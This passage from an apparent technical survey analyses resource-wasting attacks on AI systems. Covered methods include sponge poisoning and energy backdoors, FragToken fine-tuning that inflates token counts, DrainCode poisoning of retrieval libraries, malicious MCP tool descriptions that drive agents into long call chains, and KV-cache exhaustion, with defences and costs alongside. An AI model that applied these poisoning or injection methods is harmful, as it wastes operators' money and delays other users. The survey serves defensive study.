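In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues consider a company that pays someone else to train an image classifier and then checks only its accuracy. The attacker trains the classifier to have a high activation density, so that chips that skip zeros save little energy on any picture. During training, the attacker minimises

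Σ L − λ Σ E

where L is the ordinary classification error, summed over all training pictures, and E estimates the number of non-zero activations, summed over the share of pictures the attacker controls. The number λ sets how much the attacker cares about energy compared with accuracy.

Cinà and colleagues first tried the objective of the 2020 sponge attack, which rewards large activations. When they used it to train VGG16 on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, energy use fell by a quarter instead of rising, and accuracy dropped from 77 to 19 percent. A few huge activations are enough to satisfy this objective, and they conflict with weight decay, a standard part of training that keeps the weights small.

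They replaced the size of the activations with an approximate count of those that are not zero:

E = Σ a² / (a² + σ)

Here a is an activation and σ is a small constant. Like the tanh function that Krithivasan and colleagues used, each term is 0 when the activation is 0 and close to 1 for almost any other value. Training therefore makes more activations nonzero instead of enlarging a few, and the activations can all stay small.

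The table gives simulated energy use as a share of what the chip would use if it skipped no zeros. The simulator is the one Shumailov and colleagues used. The attacker controlled 15 percent of the training updates. The ceilings are calculated from the shares for clean models.

| Network and pictures | Energy, clean → poisoned | Factor | Ceiling | Accuracy, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
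| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.749 → 0.922 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 92.3% → 90.9% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.689 → 0.894 | 1.30 | 1.45 | 88.0% → 87.9% |
| ResNet-18, CelebA | 0.673 → 0.978 | 1.46 | 1.49 | 76.2% → 78.1% |
| VGG16, CelebA | 0.627 → 0.984 | 1.57 | 1.59 | 77.1% → 79.7% |

The highest factor, 1.57, is within 2 percent of the maximum for that network. In the original sponge experiments, crafted pictures raised energy use on ResNet-18 by only about 3 percent. Poisoning raises it much more, probably because the attacker can adjust every layer, while a picture has less influence on the deeper ones. The attacker doesn't need much control over training. The highest factor was still 1.56 when the attacker controlled 5 percent of the updates instead of 15.

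A buyer could demand a maximum energy use as well as a minimum accuracy, but Cinà and colleagues note that the attacker could lower λ to stay just below that maximum. The right maximum is also hard to guess, since clean networks in the table range from 0.627 to 0.749. Gu and colleagues describe a variant, the energy backdoor, that raises energy use only for inputs with a trigger, so measuring the model on ordinary pictures would not detect it.

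In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried the method on two small networks, MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, running on phones. Their experiments suggest that phones with newer AI accelerators may be more vulnerable than older ones. That would make sense if the newer chips save more energy by skipping zeros and so have more savings to lose.

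A victim can repair a poisoned network by training it further with the sign of λ reversed, which rewards zeros. On CelebA, this lowered VGG16's energy to 0.555, below the clean network's 0.627, and reduced accuracy by one percentage point. On a set of traffic signs, it only lowered VGG16's energy from 0.956 to 0.912. A good repair takes about as much computation as training a new network, so Cinà and colleagues advise victims to discard the poisoned one. A company that outsourced the training because it could not afford to do it may be unable to afford either option.

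SkipSponge uses the same mechanism but edits a model that has already been trained. It changes the biases, constants that the network adds to its sums, so that fewer sums end up at zero. Gu and colleagues report that it raised energy use by 1.4 to 13.1 percent, depending on the model and the data, and that the attacker needed less than 1 percent of the training data. SkipSponge raises energy use less than sponge poisoning does, but it is harder to detect because it changes the network far less.

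### FragToken: the same text in more tokens

A tokeniser always splits a given text in the same way, but other sequences of tokens can produce the same text. Suppose a vocabulary contains "light", "house", "li", "ght", "ho", "use" and all single letters. These sequences all read "lighthouse":

| Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|
| light + house | 2 |
| li + ght + ho + use | 4 |
| l + i + g + h + t + h + o + u + s + e | 10 |

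The tokeniser would split the word into two tokens. A language model learns from tokenised text, so it normally writes the same two tokens, but it can also write the word one letter at a time. The software that turns output tokens into text joins them together, so the user sees the same word either way, but the single-letter version takes ten decode passes instead of two.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FragToken*, fine-tuned models to prefer longer token sequences. They imagined a contractor who fine-tunes a model for a company and leaves the tokeniser unchanged. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to use the smallest possible pieces, it wrote 4.1 times as many tokens for the same text, but its accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 84 to 58 percent.

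FragToken therefore splits the training answers only part of the way. If the smallest pieces would take R times as many tokens as usual, the target is

1 + (R − 1)/2

times as many, though never less than 2 or more than 5. For an average answer, R was 4.55, which gives a target of about 2.8. The method also trains each model on its own earlier answers, so that it has to learn only the new way of splitting words and no new content. And it keeps letter combinations that are common in ordinary text together, which preserves more of what the model knows.

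The four models that Wang and colleagues tested wrote between 1.99 and 2.46 times as many tokens as the same text normally requires. Their average accuracy on three benchmarks was at most 1.5 percentage points lower than that of models trained on the same answers in ordinary tokens. The loss was larger in arithmetic, where the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84.5 percent before any fine-tuning to 78.5 percent.

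In a test with 50 ordinary requests, the altered Llama model generated 2.56 times as many tokens as the original and took 2.44 times as long, although the visible answers were 10 percent shorter. An output limit still caps the number of tokens, but it allows less text. If the same text takes 2.5 times as many tokens, a limit of 2,048 tokens cuts off an answer that would normally take 820.

Because the attack needs no trigger, ordinary traffic doesn't dilute it. If a share s of requests trigger an attack with factor A, and all requests normally cost the same, average cost rises by a factor of

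1 + s(A − 1)

Wang and colleagues tested a model poisoned with a repetition-based denial-of-service attack. The model generated 6.29 times as many tokens when every request contained the trigger. When one request in ten contained it, they measured an overall increase of 1.50 times, close to the 1.53 given by a weighted average of triggered and normal requests. FragToken increases token use on every request, so the triggered attack generates more tokens overall than FragToken only if at least 30 percent of requests contain the trigger.

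The attacks can also be combined. An instruction to be verbose raised the original model's average output from 326 to 887 tokens, and the altered model produced 2,020 tokens with the same instruction. Output grew 6.2-fold in total, by a factor of 2.7 from longer text multiplied by 2.3 from splitting the text into smaller tokens.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, five existing checks for unusual prompts and repetitive output flagged the altered model's requests and answers no more often than the original's. A simpler check might work better. An operator could re-encode each answer with the tokeniser and compare the number of tokens with the number the model generated. This ratio was 1.00 for the original models, so a ratio of 2 would stand out.

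### DrainCode: poisoned examples in a code library

Many programming assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of existing code for relevant passages and add them to the prompt. *DRAINCODE* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on this collection. The attacker adds short strings to passages of code and publishes the poisoned collection, hoping that developers will download it. The added strings make the model write longer programs, whereas OverThink's decoys make it reason for longer.

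The attacker cannot know what a developer will ask, so DrainCode uses a language model to write a plausible unfinished program for each passage. It then searches for a string that makes the end-of-sequence token less likely throughout the answer, while keeping the model's other predictions close to normal so that the requested code still works. The extra output consists mostly of functions that the program never uses.

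The tests used the benchmarks RepoEval, where the task is to write missing functions in large projects, and Odex, which has shorter tasks. The output limit was 1,024 tokens. The table shows results for two of the four models, with factors and ceilings calculated from the averages.

| Model and tasks | Tokens, ordinary → attacked | Factor | Ceiling | Energy factor | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
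| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, RepoEval | 314 → 1,024 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 33.1% → 31.9% |
| CodeQwen-7B, RepoEval | 457 → 995 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 29.9% → 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, Odex | 83 → 890 | 10.7 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 31.5% → 31.1% |
| CodeQwen-7B, Odex | 37 → 866 | 23.3 | 27.6 | 16.0 | 15.3% → 13.4% |

The paper's summary reports outputs 3 to 10 times as long and an energy increase of 49 percent, but these figures describe different cases. The 49 percent comes from CodeQwen on RepoEval, where the output only about doubled in length. Across the eight combinations of model and benchmark, that is the smallest energy increase, and the largest is sixteenfold. Nearly all the variation in the table comes from the length of the ordinary answers, because the attacked outputs all come close to the length limit.

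As a control, Wang and colleagues added a plain instruction to write long code with detailed explanations. This raised CodeQwen's output on Odex from 37 to 439 tokens, roughly half the length produced by the string found through search. The attack is also weaker against models other than the one used to find the string. Strings made on the other three models raised DeepSeek-Coder's output on RepoEval to between 600 and 620 tokens, about twice the ordinary length.

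These results probably overstate the danger to an ordinary code library, because the attacker adds up to three poisoned passages for each query so that the search finds at least one. Someone who can add only a few files to a large collection would affect far fewer requests.

### Why a limit on one response does not bound a chain

An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a calendar or a search engine. After each call, the tool's reply goes back to the model, which then decides whether to make another call or give the final answer. Each of these steps is a separate response with its own output limit. If the limit is M tokens and the agent makes n calls, the calls can add up to

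n × M

tokens. With a limit of 16,384, six calls can produce 98,304 tokens without any response exceeding its limit. If nothing limits n, the limit on each response does not bound the total at all.

The chain also gives the model more to read. If each of n calls adds m tokens to the history, the model reads m × n(n + 1)/2 earlier tokens across the later calls and the final answer. Six calls of 10,000 tokens each produce 60,000 tokens of output, but the model has to read 210,000 tokens of history. A system that keeps the history in its KV cache can avoid processing most of it again, though every decode step still reads from the cache.

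*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a malicious tool server. Agents often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard in which each tool comes with a text description explaining how to use it. The attacker changes the descriptions and the server's replies so that a task that normally takes one call seems to require several, and the model must write a long stretch of useless text for each. After the last call, the server returns the correct result, and the agent completes the task.

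Zhou and colleagues tested six models in a simulator on two task collections, ToolBench and BFCL. A search program refined the wording. The last column shows the output with a hand-written version of that wording.

| Model and tasks | Ordinary tokens | Attacked | Factor | Hand-written attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 37,937 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 71,032 |
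| Qwen3-32B, ToolBench | 638 | 65,273 | 102 | 37,425 |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 51,938 |

The headline factor of 658 is a ratio of output tokens, and it comes from the model with the shortest ordinary answers. The smallest factor in the table, 66, represents almost 84,000 added tokens, compared with 57,000 for Mistral Large. All the averages are between 58 and 92 percent of the 98,304 tokens that six full calls allow. The number of calls was a setting in the experiment, so a longer chain could have produced a higher factor.

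Most of the effect comes from the structure of the attack. The hand-written version alone led to tens of thousands of tokens, and the search added 15 to 106 percent. The search also made the attack more reliable. With the refined wording, the agent both followed the long procedure and reached the right result in 76 to 96 percent of tasks.

The simulator used fixed tool replies and simple tasks that need only one tool. Agents in real use often make dozens of calls, which would raise ordinary resource use and so lower the factor by which the attack multiplies it. A few extra calls would also be harder to notice. To bound resource use, an operator has to limit the tokens or calls of the whole session. In tests of such limits, the attack often succeeded within the permitted amount, so the limits capped the waste but did not prevent it.

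### Comparing the routes

The table summarises what each route requires of the attacker and what it means for the defender. The entries on removal apply only if the defender has found the cause.

| Route | Access needed | How long it lasts | Visible in the input | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An account | One request | Yes, in the user's prompt | Reject the request |
| Document | A way to get text into the material the model reads | While the system keeps retrieving it | Yes, in the retrieved text | Delete the document |
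| Tool | Control of a tool server the agent uses | While the agent stays connected | Yes, in the tool's descriptions and replies | Disconnect the tool |
| Training | Control of part of the training or its data | In every copy of the model, sometimes even after further training | No, except for a trigger | Retrain the model or replace it |
| Edited weights | Access to the model before the victim runs it | While the victim uses that file | No | Restore a clean file |
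| Flipped bits | Knowledge of the weights and a program on the same server | Until the system reloads clean weights | No | Reload the model from disk |

The routes that are hardest for an outsider to use also leave the least evidence in the input. A prompt filter that can catch a strange string will miss an attack that alters the model's weights, because the prompt can be an ordinary question. To detect that attack, the operator has to examine the model or measure how much computation it uses.

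How hard an attack is to remove depends mainly on whether a clean copy exists. Flipping bits requires the most access, but it changes only the copy in memory, so a reload can undo it if the stored file is actually read again. Yan and colleagues warn that an operating system may instead supply the corrupted copy it already holds in memory. Regularly checking the weights in use against a stored checksum, a short number calculated from the original file, would reveal the change.

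A checksum doesn't protect against sponge poisoning or FragToken if the model was compromised before delivery, because the checksum was computed from the altered model. If the contractor started from a public model, the buyer can at least run both versions on the same ordinary requests and compare the tokens, time and energy they use. The buyer has no original to compare against if the contractor trained the network from scratch.

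## When extra computation becomes harm: who waits and who pays

An amplification factor describes one request or one component. To conclude that an attack denies anyone service, one has to accept four premises:

1. The input makes the system do more work than a comparable ordinary input would.
2. That work costs time, energy or money.
3. Someone other than the attacker bears the cost.
4. The system, or the budget of whoever runs it, cannot absorb the cost.

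Gu and colleagues point out that most studies measure the resources the model uses but omit the details of the surrounding system needed to tell whether anything fails. Doubling the computation can be enough to overload a busy service, but even a hundredfold increase doesn't always harm anyone.

### Whether the input works on the actual target

There is strong evidence that an input can cause extra work when the attacker has the target model or can query it many times, but much weaker evidence for a single attempt on an unfamiliar model. For example, the 2020 sponge examples and Chatter Attack's prefixes both lost most of their effect on models they were not made for. Replacing a model for any reason therefore probably makes some of an attacker's existing inputs ineffective.

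### From one slow stage to the whole system

Extra work in one stage delays the user only in proportion to that stage's share of the total time. Suppose a stage normally takes a share f of the time and an attack slows it by a factor A. If the stages run one after another and the attack changes nothing else, the total time rises by a factor of

A_total = 1 + f(A − 1)

This explains why the hypothetical chatbot at the start took only 67 times as long to produce 200 times as many tokens. Writing accounts for a third of the time that a 20-token answer takes, so multiplying the tokens by 200 multiplies the total time by 1 + 199/3, or about 67. For a 1,000-token essay, writing takes 96 percent of the time, so the total time grows almost in proportion to the number of tokens.

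The formula also works backwards. SlowTrack's average factors of 453.8 for the tracking stage and 28.4 for the whole camera system give

f = (28.4 − 1) / (453.8 − 1) ≈ 0.06

So tracking normally took about 6 percent of the time. This is an estimate because both figures are averages, and averages of ratios may not fit the formula exactly.

A system with a deadline can tolerate some delay. If it normally finishes in time T and has until D, Gu and colleagues show that it misses the deadline only when

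A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

If a camera system's deadline is twice its normal processing time, and its tracker takes 6 percent of that processing time, the tracker can run up to about 18 times slower before the system misses the deadline. If the attacked stage took 90 percent of the processing time, a slowdown by a factor of 2.1 would be enough to miss it.

The share f can also change with the attacker's choices. AESOP attacks a chain of models in which the content of the data determines which models run. Gu and colleagues report that it raised the number of operations by a factor of 117 when it targeted only the most vulnerable model, and by a factor of 2,407 when it targeted the data's whole path through the chain. If two stages run at the same time, however, slowing the faster one does not increase their total running time until it becomes the slower of the two.

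### What a token costs in energy

A language model's energy use per output token depends heavily on how many requests share the GPU, because they also share the work of reading the weights. The table gives measurements on two Nvidia data-centre GPUs, the H100 (*Inference for Reasoning Models*, 2026) and the newer B200 (Chung, Wu and colleagues, *Where Do the Joules Go?*, 2026).

| Model, GPU and task | Requests at once | Joules per output token |
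|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, H100, school arithmetic | 1 | 4.70 |
| Qwen3-8B, H100, school arithmetic | 16 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B, H100, school arithmetic | 64 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, H100, school arithmetic | 1 | 12.85 |
| Qwen3-32B, H100, school arithmetic | 64 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B, B200, chat | up to 512 | 0.151 |
| Qwen3-32B, B200, long reasoning | up to 128 | 0.312 |

An attack that adds 10,000 tokens to an answer from Qwen3-8B would use about 47 kilojoules on an H100 handling no other requests, but only about 1 kilojoule if the request were handled alongside 63 others. These figures cover only the GPU. According to Chung and colleagues, such chips account for 50 to 70 percent of a data centre's energy use.

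The linear rise in energy that Wang and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* followed this line on an older A100:

E = 1.72 × output tokens − 6.48 joules

Other measurements depart from this nearly proportional rise in both directions.

Energy use can rise more slowly than the number of output tokens because part of it doesn't depend on the length of the answer. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, ran a small Llama model on an H200 GPU in batches of 16 requests, with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. When they raised the output from 10 to 512 tokens per request, the total energy for the batch rose from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules. Energy rose only fivefold while output grew 51-fold, because processing the long prompts and setting up the run took about 1.1 kilojoules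 before the output was generated.

Energy per token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules in the same test, so an operator who watches only that figure would see an improvement while an attack was using five times as much energy in total.

Energy can also rise faster than the number of tokens. Chung and colleagues compared chat with long reasoning on Qwen3-32B. The average reasoning output was 11 times as long (7,035 tokens, up from 627), but each response used 23 times as much energy (2,192 joules, up from 95). Reading a longer history meant that each token took about 1.5 times as much energy, even with the same number of requests on the GPU. The longer histories also took up so much memory that only 128 requests fitted at once instead of 512, which raised the energy per token by a further factor of about 1.4.

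The two results are compatible. When a prompt is long and its answer is short, most of the work is fixed, so extra tokens in the answer add relatively little. Once answers are long enough to crowd other requests out of memory, each extra token slows everyone on the machine more.

The electricity for one attack costs very little. At 0.312 joules per token, 10,000 extra tokens use 0.87 watt-hours, which costs less than a hundredth of a cent at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Machine time costs more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* assumes that an H100 rents for $4 per hour and calculates a cost of $7.96 per million output tokens when the GPU handles one request at a time, compared with $0.063 when it handles many. The 10,000 extra tokens would cost about 8 cents in the first case and 0.06 cents in the second.

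An attack on an idle machine adds only some electricity to the operator's costs, because the operator pays the rent in any case. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that such an attack costs the operator 8 cents more. On a full machine, the same tokens take the place of someone else's answer, and the operator loses that revenue or has to rent another GPU.

### Continuous batching

The sender of a sponge example also waits for the answer, so the attack harms others only if it delays their requests too. That depends on how the server groups requests.

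In static batching, the server collects a group of requests, runs them together and starts the next group only when every request has finished. Suppose a server has four places, and three requests need 100 tokens each while a hostile one needs 4,000. At 35 milliseconds per token, the short answers finish after 3.5 seconds, but their places stay empty for more than two minutes while the hostile request runs.

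Continuous batching removes this delay by letting the server replace finished requests after every decode step. When the short answers finish after 3.5 seconds, three waiting requests take their places immediately. The hostile request keeps one of the four places, and the other three continue to serve ordinary users.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested how well this protects other users. They ran Qwen3-8B with 16 request slots on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. They generated the hostile requests with LoopLLM, an attack that makes a model repeat itself.

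Even when 50 to 75 percent of requests were hostile, ordinary users' time to first token (the wait before text appears) rose by only about 3 to 6 percent, and their time per output token (the average interval between tokens after that) rose by about 7 percent.

Wang and colleagues also show that, in this situation, one hostile request delays the start of another user's answer by at most its own prefill time divided by the number of places. With a prefill of 100 milliseconds and 16 places, the delay is at most 6.25 milliseconds, however long the hostile answer becomes.

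The small rise in time per output token has a different cause. Longer hostile answers add to the history stored in the KV cache, which the GPU has to read in each decode step, and this slows the step for everyone in the group. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by timing the parts of the computation separately. Attention took longer as the cache filled up, while the parts that don't read the cache took the same time as before.

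The protection works only while places are free. The average number of places in use equals the number of requests arriving per second times the average number of seconds each one runs. If two requests arrive per second and each runs for 3 seconds, they occupy an average of 6 of the 16 places. If half of the requests run ten times as long, the average demand rises to 33 places, and new requests have to wait even with continuous batching. The bound by Wang and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that the system is less than about 94 percent busy and has spare memory.

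### How much memory one request occupies

A server can also run out of memory for the KV cache while it still has places and computing power to spare. The size of the cache follows from the model's design. *Minima-KV* (2026) gives the formula for ordinary attention:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer makes in parallel, and the head size is the length of each key or value list. Qwen3.6-27B has 16 layers that keep a growing cache, with 4 key-value heads of size 256 and 2 bytes per number, so each token takes

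2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes

The model's other 48 layers keep a fixed-size summary instead. The table compares this model with three others, using the per-token sizes from *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026).

| Model | Cache per token | 2,048 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.066 MB | 0.13 GB | 2.1 GB |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 0.069 MB | 0.14 GB | 2.3 GB |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.33 MB | 0.68 GB | 10.8 GB |
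| Llama 405B | 0.52 MB | 1.1 GB | 17 GB |

DeepSeek-V2 needs little memory because it stores compressed keys and values. A text of the same length takes about five to eight times as much memory on either of the Llama models.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that a server running Qwen3-14B on one H100 had room for 245,088 tokens in its cache. That fits 119 requests of 2,048 tokens, counting prompt and answer, but only 7 requests of 32,768 tokens. Sixty of the shorter requests would fill about half the cache, leaving room for only three of the longer ones.

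A request's cache fills memory gradually, growing by one token per step. At 35 milliseconds per token, an answer takes about 19 minutes to reach 32,768 tokens. During that time, its cache averages about half of its final size.

### What happens when the shared memory is full

Wang and colleagues found that long answers alone hardly delayed anyone, so they built an attack that aims to exhaust the KV-cache memory all users share. When that memory is full, the server stops admitting new requests, even short ones. It may also have to remove running requests and recompute their caches later, which takes computing time away from everyone else.

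A later experiment compared the attack with three older ones on a single GPU, under a heavier load than in the first. The table shows ordinary users' average time to first token in seconds. The last row shows results for the strongest version of the attack on shared memory.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
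| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Attack on shared memory | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

Exhausting the memory made ordinary users wait between 16 and 105 seconds for the first word. Wang and colleagues report increases of 75 to 742 times in their abstract, but the waiting times are easier to judge, because the normal wait is only an eighth of a second and even a short delay is a large multiple of that.

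The middle rows show exceptions to the claim that older attacks fail against modern servers. LoopLLM and ExtendAttack were not designed to exhaust memory, yet they slowed ordinary users' requests by a factor of 6 to 166. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack caused almost as much delay as the attack on shared memory. In each of these cases the server had to remove running requests between 89 and 3,414 times per run, so its memory had filled up anyway. Long answers that are harmless to other users when a server has memory to spare can therefore harm them when its memory is nearly full.

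The averages can also obscure how unevenly the delay is spread across requests. Under LoopLLM, 99 percent of the ordinary requests to the DeepSeek model started within about 0.56 seconds, so a few very long waits must have raised the average to 1.07 seconds.

Engorgio didn't delay anyone, perhaps because its prompts didn't produce long answers on these models. Wang and colleagues sent 4,613 of them to Qwen3-8B at a total cost of $1.18. At their example price of $1.50 per million output tokens, that would pay for at most 170 tokens per request, compared with about 1,800 for LoopLLM. If this estimate is right, Engorgio's result is weak evidence of how well continuous batching handles long answers, because the attack didn't produce them.

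All of these experiments used vLLM's default settings, with no limit on how much memory one customer may occupy. Wang and colleagues claim only that the attack is effective in that setting.

### Spare capacity

A system that can absorb the extra work suffers no denial of service, even if other people's requests share the machine. Wang and colleagues kept their attack equally strong and spread the model over more GPUs, which gave the shared cache more room. Going from two GPUs to four greatly reduced the delay for ordinary users, and with eight the attack no longer worked. The same server was easier to overload in busy hours, when ordinary requests already filled part of the memory.

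The effect of extra work grows sharply near full capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server, random arrivals and varying service times, the average time a request spends waiting and running is

service time / (1 − u)

where u is the share of capacity in use. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called GateDrain that raised the demand on a shared cloud service by a factor of only 2.16. The table shows what that factor would do in the simple model.

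| Normal use of capacity | Use under attack | Factor in average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 1.4 |
| 30% | 65% | 2.0 |
| 40% | 86% | 4.4 |
| 45% | 97% | 20 |
| 50% | 108% | No limit, because the queue keeps growing |

In the GateDrain experiments, the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary requests rose by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8, depending on the pattern of arrivals. Measuring the attacker's own waiting time or the increase in work would not have shown this.

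A queue can also outlast the attack. If 1,000 requests are waiting when the last hostile request finishes, and the server handles 10 more requests per second than arrive, ordinary users keep waiting for another 100 seconds. An operator would therefore want to know both how slow the service becomes and how long it takes to recover.

A system that drops work to stay on time replaces the delay with a different kind of harm. Gu and colleagues report that under AESOP, the target's throughput had to collapse or the target had to discard 96.7 percent of its data. For a car, the outcome depends on how the control software handles a late result. The car may steer on outdated information and crash, or it may stop safely and the passengers lose only the use of it.

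### When the attacker pays per token

Continuous batching can keep a hostile request from delaying others, but somebody still pays for the tokens. If the attacker has an ordinary pay-per-use account, the attacker pays most of the bill. At $1.50 per million output tokens, a 16,384-token answer costs 2.5 cents. Generating it on the busy H100 described above would cost the provider about 0.1 cents in machine time. The price and the machine cost come from different models, so the margin is only illustrative, but a provider that charges well above its costs earns money from wasted tokens.

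A price per token doesn't exactly match the provider's costs. A token of long reasoning on Qwen3-32B took twice as much energy as a token of chat, but users would pay the same for both at a single rate. The provider loses money on long answers only if its margin is smaller than this difference in cost.

The attacker's bill doesn't include other customers' waiting time. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the strongest version of the memory attack cost 42 cents per run on Qwen3-8B and delayed everyone else on a single GPU by an average of 36 seconds. On Gemma3-12B, it cost 46 cents and the average delay was 105 seconds. Filling a large service's many GPUs would cost correspondingly more, but the example shows that charging for tokens doesn't by itself make an attack on other users expensive.

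### When the attacker has a flat subscription

With a fixed monthly price, extra tokens cost the subscriber nothing, so the provider pays for them. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and allows 3,000 messages. A typical customer sends 500 messages and receives 717 tokens for each, the average for chat that Chung and colleagues measured. An attacker sends all 3,000 and receives 18,759 tokens for each, the average that ReasoningBomb's puzzles produced.

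| Subscriber | Output tokens per month | Cost at $0.063 per million | Cost at $7.96 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.36 million | $0.02 | $2.85 |
| Attacker | 56 million | $3.55 | $448 |

The attacker uses 157 times as many tokens for the same price. The provider loses money on this subscription if a million tokens cost it more than about 36 cents, which lies between the two H100 figures. A larger model would cost more per token than the models in those measurements, so the provider would start losing money after fewer tokens.

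One such subscriber would hardly affect a large provider, but a thousand could. Together they would pay $20,000 a month, and at the lower cost the provider would still make a profit. The limit on messages doesn't determine whether the provider loses money, because it applies to the number of requests, while the cost depends on tokens.

### When a business pays for its users' requests

Many companies put a chatbot on their website and pay a model provider for every token. Visitors pay nothing and may not need an account. If an ordinary reply has 200 tokens, 100,000 replies cost the company $30 at $1.50 per million tokens. If an attacker makes each reply 16,384 tokens long, 100,000 replies cost about $2,460.

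This attack can cause harm even if no other visitor has to wait. The provider's machines may handle the extra load easily, and the provider earns more revenue, but the company has to pay a larger bill. A spending limit set with the provider caps the bill, but the chatbot stops working once the limit is reached, and the attack becomes an ordinary denial of service.

Security specialists call this denial of wallet. Hatagale, in *What is a denial of wallet attack?*, describes it as a denial of service that the victim pays for, with examples including very long prompts, requests for long outputs and agent tasks that loop. The OWASP project, which publishes lists of common software risks, covers it under "unbounded consumption".

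A sponge example can cause denial of wallet by raising the cost of each request. An attacker can also cause it by sending a very large number of ordinary requests. At 200 tokens per reply, running up the same $2,460 would take about 8.2 million ordinary messages, which are much easier to notice than 100,000 sponge examples.

Some people run up a company's bill without wanting to harm it. *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) describes outsiders who trick a support chatbot into doing other work for them. They are happy with a short answer if it solves their problem, whereas a denial-of-wallet attacker has no use for the answer and wants it to be as long as possible to raise the company's bill.

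### Stolen access

LLMjacking also leaves a company with a large bill, but it starts with stolen access. The security company Sysdig defines it as unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models through compromised credentials, programming interfaces or exposed access points. The term dates from May 2024. The thieves use the access themselves or sell it, so they want the model to work normally and have no reason to make it waste tokens.

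Mandiant, Google's security business, described LLMjacking in Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). According to Mandiant figures quoted in Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026), fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and totalled $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access.

These sums reflect the amount of use and do not measure amplification. At $1.50 per million output tokens, $100,000 would buy about 67 billion tokens. Thieves probably reach such sums partly by choosing more expensive models, and according to Muncaster they also rent GPU hardware on the victim's account.

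LLMjacking and denial-of-wallet attacks need different remedies. A victim of LLMjacking can stop the charges by revoking the stolen key. A company under a denial-of-wallet attack has no stolen key to revoke, because the attacker uses its public chatbot as any customer would. Limiting answer length would reduce the bill from sponge examples but hardly affect a thief who sends millions of normal requests.

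### Sponge attacks outside research

There seems to be no publicly documented case of someone using a sponge example against a live service outside research. The 2020 test on Microsoft's translator reached a commercial system, but it was research. By contrast, named investigators have documented LLMjacking incidents, with dates and known losses.

The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one. A long answer to a strange prompt looks much like ordinary use, and a company whose chatbot bill doubles may assume that more people are using it. But an attacker who wants money also has better options than making a model waste tokens, such as stealing access and reselling it.

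The closest known case is a web page that Google described in April 2026. Hidden instructions on the page are meant to lure AI systems to a second page, which sends an endless stream of text. Google suggests that the page's author might hope to waste resources or cause timeouts. The trap seems intended to keep AI systems away from the website, and Google gives no figures for how much time or computation it wastes. Its aim resembles that of a sponge attack, but the waste comes from waiting for text and perhaps reading it, and the trap may not make a model generate a longer answer.

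Google found the page in a search for hidden instructions on public websites. SecurityWeek reports that Google looked for known patterns in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. Such a search would probably miss a decoy problem like OverThink's if its wording didn't match a known pattern, and it could not detect prompts that attackers type directly into a chatbot.

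## Limits, detection and scheduling: what each defence bounds

Shumailov and colleagues proposed a defence in the paper that introduced the attack. Before deploying a model, the operator runs ordinary inputs through it, measures the time or energy each one takes and sets a cut-off. If a later input reaches the cut-off, the system stops processing it and returns an error. This limits what any input can use, so the operator doesn't have to recognise an attack.

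*Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks* considers a limit on the energy used per inference good enough in many cases where an attacker wants to drain a battery. The limit is less help to a self-driving car, which still needs to know what is ahead when its vision system returns an error. For such systems, the paper recommends designing for the worst case and adding a fallback. It cites draft safety standards under which a confused car slows to a stop in its lane and alerts the driver.

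### Which honest requests a cut-off loses

Suppose a chatbot handles 10,000 honest requests a day. The average answer has 300 tokens, and 99 percent of answers have at most 2,000. A cut-off at 2,000 tokens then rejects 100 honest requests a day, nearly all of them from one group of users in this example.

| Kind of request | Requests per day | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 9,000 | 0 | 0% |
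| Letters and summaries | 800 | 10 | 1.25% |
| Long reports and programs | 200 | 90 | 45% |

The operator sees an overall error rate of 1 percent, but requests for long reports or programs fail 45 percent of the time. Each rejected request runs to 2,000 tokens before it fails. Together these failures waste 200,000 tokens a day, and more if people try again.

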